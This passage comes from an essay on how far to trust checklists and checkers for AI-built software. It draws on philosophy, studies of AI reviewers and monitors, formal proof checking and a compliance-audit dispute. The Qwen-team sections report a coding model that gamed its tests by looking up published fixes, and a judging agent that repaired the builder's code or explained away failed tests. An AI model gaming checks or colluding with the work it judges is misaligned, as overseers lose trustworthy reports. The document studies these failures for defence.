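An audit only shows how often a completed list is wrong if the auditor judges the work correctly. The firm could hire a second auditor to check the first, but would then have to decide how far to trust the second. Criteria raise the same problem. The firm judges its seven criteria for the download feature by standards such as "every criterion has a source" and "at least one criterion fails when someone deletes the ownership check". Those standards are also a checklist, and they can have gaps. For example, neither of these two would prompt anyone to consider colleagues who work for the same customer.

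### The regress

The problem can be written as an argument:

1. The firm may trust a list only after validating it.
2. Validating a list means judging it by criteria for good lists.
3. Those criteria form another list, which the firm must also validate before relying on it.

The third step leads back to the second, so the firm could never trust any list.

The ancient Greek sceptics used arguments like this against every claim to knowledge, and Sextus Empiricus recorded them in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Albert called the result the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who said he had pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Someone who has to justify a claim, and then justify the justification, can do one of three things:

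- Carry on forever, with a new list to judge each list.
- Go in a circle. The agent's list is good because a reviewing model approved it, and the reviewing model is reliable because it approves good lists like this one.
- Stop somewhere without proof. The firm's owner says that customers must not see one another's documents, and that is the end of it.

The trilemma shows that nobody can prove a list valid without assuming something, but some assumptions are less doubtful than others. A firm that stops checking at "I signed in as Ana and could not open Ben's contract" is in a much better position than one that stops at "the agent says its list is complete". The trilemma's first premise is also stricter than the firm needs, because a check that cuts false passes from one job in ten to one in fifty is worth having even if nobody has proved the check correct.

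### Starting from cases

In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a related circle. To decide which beliefs count as knowledge, we seem to need a criterion. But to tell whether a criterion is good, we need to see whether it picks out the things we know. Chisholm called people who start from a criterion "methodists" and people who start from particular cases "particularists". He sided with the particularists, while admitting that this begged the question against the sceptic.

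Testing a list on work of known quality applies particularism. When a list and a clear case disagree, the list usually needs to change. The firm wrote criterion 7, for example, because one customer had read another's contract, which anyone could see was wrong without a list.

Checking criteria against cases works only when people can recognise a wrong case. A wrong stress calculation looks much like a right one, and even reference answers can be mistaken, as some were in the RubricCraft study. In practice, people use cases to find bad criteria, and sometimes a well-supported criterion shows that the verdict on a case was wrong.

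The sociologist Harry Collins found a version of the circle in laboratories. *Changing Order* (1985) discusses the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported around 1970 that large metal bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found no such waves. A good detector was one that gave the right result, but the physicists disputed whether such strong waves were reaching the Earth, so they also disagreed about whose experiments had been done well. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. The problem didn't arise with lasers, because anyone could see whether a laser worked.

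The download feature, like the laser, can be checked directly. Someone signs in as Ana, pastes in the address of Ben's contract and sees whether it downloads. A due-diligence report can be more like the gravitational waves. If two experienced reviewers disagree about whether a clause in a supplier's contract is a serious risk, testing the checklist won't settle it, because to run the test they would already have to know whether a report that omits the clause is wrong.

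Collins also questioned calibration. Weber's critics had tested their detectors with electrical pulses of known strength, but that test is informative only if gravitational waves affect a detector in much the same way. Tests with seeded faults similarly assume that real mistakes resemble the planted ones. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results, including errors in the analysis, and that ordinary scientific argument ended the dispute. If Franklin is right, the regress is less serious than it sounds. Even on Collins's account, it matters only where people disagree about the right answer, so the firm can reduce the problem by getting the people involved to agree on some clear failures before anyone tests the list.

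### Adding a model to review the criteria

One response to the regress is to add another level of checking and measure its effect. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, trained a model to answer open-ended questions and, at the same time, to write new criteria for judging the answers. For each question, the model wrote eight answers and four sets of criteria based on the differences between those answers. A frozen copy of the model from before this training then reviewed every proposed criterion.

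For medical questions, the reviewer rejected a criterion if it conflicted with medical facts, could not be measured, duplicated an existing one, was trivial, rewarded length for its own sake or required an irrelevant format. A larger model graded the answers on the remaining criteria. Training rewarded the first model for good answers and for criteria that passed the review.

Three people with experience of medical checklists audited the stored criteria for 20 questions after each of four passes through the training data. The table gives the share they judged invalid for the smaller of the two models in the study:

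| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reviewer | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without the reviewer | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

The reviewer helped. Without it, training lowered the model's score on one medical benchmark from 49.3 to 47.8 but raised its score on another benchmark from 34.2 to 43.1. Someone who looked only at the second benchmark would have thought the unreviewed criteria were working well.

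The new level also has weaknesses. The most serious for someone worried about false passes is that its instructions cover faults in proposed criteria but not missing criteria. Given the agent's original six criteria for the download feature, a reviewer like this could accept all six and never mention other people's documents.

The reviewer also started out as the same model as the writer, so it may make the same factual mistakes. For both model sizes, half of the invalid criteria left at the end were factual conflicts, though the counts are small (four of eight and three of six).

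The rise in invalid criteria from 1.1% to 5.1% is also a warning, though the counts were just 2 and 8. Because the training rewarded criteria that the reviewer accepted, the writer may have learned which invalid ones it would accept. That can't be the whole explanation, since the share of invalid criteria rose much further without a reviewer.

The reviewer agreed with the human auditors' verdicts 78.5% of the time for the smaller model and 81.2% for the larger one. To measure this agreement, Guan and colleagues had to add another level of checking, the majority vote of three people. They chose to stop there, which is reasonable for a research project.

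### Checkers go out of date

Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Verification Horizon* that no single checker, however good, would end the regress, at least for coding agents. Every test, checklist or judging model only stands in for what people want, and training a builder to satisfy it makes the mismatch worse, because the builder also gets better at passing without doing what people wanted. A checker that worked well for one builder may therefore fail for a later one, and the team concludes that checkers and builders have to develop together.

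The team wants a checker to be usable at scale, faithful to what people want and hard to game, and says most methods manage only two of these. Tests can be used at scale and are fairly hard to game, but they cover little of the request. Judging models can also be used at scale and can assess more of the request, but a strong builder can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and hard to game, but there are too few experts to use it at scale.

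In one experiment, researchers trained a coding model using tests as the reward. Without further safeguards, an average of 28.6% of its attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. The researchers then added a monitor that read each attempt's log and penalised shortcuts. They regularly searched new attempts for tricks missing from the monitor's list and added them. Passes that involved a known shortcut fell to 0.6% of attempts, and passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

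These figures support the argument, but they probably overstate how well the monitor worked. The monitor itself classified attempts as clean, so a trick it couldn't recognise would have counted as honest work. The experiment also compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

Updating a checker doesn't always improve it, either. The team wrote successive versions of the instructions for an agent that judges whole programs, and measured how often it picked the best of a small group of programs written for the same task. The rate rose from 57.9% with the first version to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which added long lists of prohibited commands and other rules. The team determined which program was best using each project's original tests, which the team itself considers only a partial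 stand-in for what people want.

The firm isn't training a model, so it puts less pressure on its checks than Alibaba does. But it switches builders when a better one comes out, and it may have agents retry until they pass, so it too should trust a checker only for a limited time.

### Waiting to see what happens

If each level of checking needs another, the firm has to stop at something other than a further list. One option is to check the outcome, by releasing the download feature and seeing whether customers get their own documents and nobody else's. Real use can reveal problems that no one thought to put on a list.

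But the evidence arrives after the false pass has done its damage. A misaligned button is easy to fix after a customer complains, but if a bug lets a competitor read a contract, fixing the code doesn't make the contract secret again.

Outcomes can also be hard to interpret. The Qwen team had a model label the sentiment of professional developers' messages to a coding assistant across more than 125,000 sessions. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Most users moved on to the next task when the assistant did well. Moving on could also mean that they hadn't noticed a fault yet, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the work is right. The firm could make outcomes more informative by logging each download with the document's owner, releasing the feature to a few test accounts first, and keeping a way to switch it off.

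### A base small enough to inspect

Another option is to arrange the work so that everything depends on a small part that people can examine closely. Mathematics provides an extreme example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the publication Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

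Nobody has to read 17 million lines to accept the result, because Lean passes every finished proof to its kernel, a comparatively small program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. The rules are the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however confident the writer was. People can study the kernel and also run the proof through separately written checkers, so that a bug in one program is less likely to let a mistake through.

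People still have to trust the checking programs and the machines that run them, confirm that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms, and make sure that the theorem the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the hypothesis in only a few lines, as the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes the number 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean assigns it one.

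A careful reader can examine those lines and the definitions behind them. If someone had defined "zeta function" so that it had no zeros, the statement would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a proof of it, but we would learn nothing about prime numbers from it. The kernel verifies the proof, but people who know what the hypothesis means still have to validate the statement.

The proof has since become shorter. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version. The shorter length helps mathematicians who want to understand the argument, but it doesn't change what a reader has to inspect before accepting that the theorem is true.

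Most requests can't be stated so exactly. The Qwen team mentions Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. But a builder can still make one particular program easy to check. The firm could have all downloads go through a single short function that compares the document's owner with the signed-in user. A developer could read that function in a few minutes. Someone would still have to confirm that there is no other way to reach the files, and the function would still be wrong if "owner" meant the customer company when the firm meant the employee.

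### A person who answers for the decision

Often the checking stops with a named person who accepts the work and answers for it if it is wrong. This person can ask the client what they meant, refuse to be hurried, and consider things missing from the checklist. They also have something to lose, which gives them a reason to check carefully.

But making someone responsible for the work doesn't give them more time or knowledge to check it. Levent Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If a mathematician can fall behind the model on their own problem, the owner of a small firm can't be expected to judge thousands of lines of unfamiliar code by reading them. A signature is most informative when the signer can say what they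 examined, such as the access rules, the disputed verdicts and five downloads from different accounts. If one person approves 60 jobs in an afternoon, the signatures record who is responsible but provide very little evidence about the work.

### People who want different verdicts

The firm could also rely on people who lose out when bad work passes. A large customer that wants its contracts kept private has a strong reason to test the download feature thoroughly, as does an outside tester whom the firm pays for each real fault. Neither needs a perfect checklist, because both have a reason to look for faults it omits.

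This works only while the builder's and the checker's interests differ. A tester who wants to be hired again may go easy on the firm, and a tester paid per fault may exaggerate trivial faults, which causes false fails. The builder and the checker can also come to want the same thing without agreeing to cheat, for example when both would like the job to be over.

Telling a model to be critical may not be enough. Although nobody had told it to help the builder, the Qwen team's judging agent sometimes repaired the builder's code before grading it, ran the project's existing tests when it should have written its own, or explained away failed tests. Even a checker that does look for faults can miss the same ones the builder missed.

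### Writing, applying and accrediting

Institutions combine these stopping points by dividing the checking among different bodies. Many software companies, for example, get certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The standards organisation ISO writes the criteria, certification companies apply them to businesses, and national accreditation bodies assess the certification companies. The accreditation bodies also assess one another under international agreements, so the checking at the top is circular, which is the second option in the trilemma.

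A circle like that still has some value, because an accreditation body that approves careless certifiers risks losing the recognition of the others. But preparing the evidence and judging it have to be separate in daily work as well as in the rules. If the company that prepares the evidence also drafts the checker's conclusions, the checker may do little more than sign them.

Delve is an American start-up that sells compliance software. Much of the dispute about it concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's security measures. deepdelver (2026), an anonymous writer who says they work for one of Delve's customers, alleges in the post *Delve* that the start-up generated the auditors' test procedures, conclusions and final reports before any independent review took place, and that the audit firms then approved them with little scrutiny. The post also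 alleges that the platform gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened.

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that licensed auditors independently test the controls and that only they issue the final reports and opinions. It also says that customers can choose their own auditor and that standard wording is normal in this kind of work. In another statement, Delve calls the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

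The extent of AI's involvement is also disputed. Delve sold its product as AI-based, but deepdelver describes it as "practically devoid of any real AI" and mostly templates and pre-filled forms. Delve replies that deepdelver ignored more than 600 automated tests and acknowledged in the same post that Delve's AI had automated 70% of a security questionnaire. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well AI models audit. If the allegations are true, it is better evidence of how the separation between preparing and judging can disappear, which could happen with or without AI.

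Sherry wrote in *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine *Inc.*, that technology firms were distancing themselves from Delve. Infinity Compliance, citing ET, reports that Delve and its backer Y Combinator have since parted ways, and that Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory of start-ups. None of this establishes that the allegations are true.

The post's author says their own company, a Delve customer, adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. The author also says that seeing well-known names among Delve's customers had reassured them. If that account is right, the accountable people were too busy to check, and each customer may have taken comfort from the others. Even so, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied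 on them may bear the liability.

A small firm can separate these roles without much bureaucracy. If the owner approves the criteria and an independent checker applies them, only the accreditor's role is left to fill. A third person can fill it by occasionally giving the checker work with a planted fault, and replacing the checker if it keeps missing such faults. The firm should be wary if one supplier provides the agent, the checklist template and the checker, even under different names. It can also look at whether the checker dated any conclusions before it opened the files, since those conclusions can't be based on the files.

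### How deep to check

Every stopping point has weaknesses, so the firm has to decide how many checks to run on a job, and that should depend mainly on what a false pass would cost. Suppose 1,000 jobs have passed their checklists and 50 of them are wrong. Each further check costs $50 per job. The first catches half of the errors, the second catches a fifth of those left, and the third catches a tenth of those left, because the easy errors are caught first and the checks miss some of the same errors. Jobs found to be wrong leave the group.

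| Further check | Cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | 25 | $2,000 | 25 |
| Second | $48,750 | 5 | $9,750 | 20 |
| Third | $48,500 | 2 | $24,250 | 18 |

If a false pass typically costs the firm $500, none of these checks is worth buying. At $5,000 only the first is, and at $50,000 all three are. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of false fails, which would make every check less worthwhile. But they show why always adding another review is a poor policy. The firm might do better to spend the money for the third check on a different kind of evidence, such as a short access function that someone can read or an afternoon with a hostile tester.

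The decision about where to stop checking should take into account the harm a mistake could do to other people, and irreversible harm should count for much more than inconvenience. The builder's own tests and a quick look are enough for a change to a button's colour, but a change to who can open customers' contracts needs an independent checker, a small piece of code that a person has read, and someone accountable for the release.

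A good argument against stopping there is that the rule depends on the firm knowing how much harm a false pass would do, and that estimate is also unchecked. A download button sounds like a minor feature. If the agent that forgot about other customers' documents also rates the risk of its own job, it will probably rate it low for the same reason, and the job that most needs a second check won't get one. Small errors can also add up, because an agent that leaves out an ownership check once may do so in 30 features. The customers whose contracts are exposed also had no say in how much checking was enough.

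This objection shows that the firm shouldn't rely on its estimate of the stakes alone. Someone other than the builder should rate the risk by what the work can reach, such as customers' files, payments or passwords, rather than by how small the change looks. Random audits that include seemingly harmless jobs would show whether the ratings are wrong.

The objection doesn't justify adding reviewers without limit. The firm would learn almost nothing from another reviewer who reads the same request and also thinks of a download button as a minor feature. It would probably learn more from an hour with a customer who worries about who can read their contracts.
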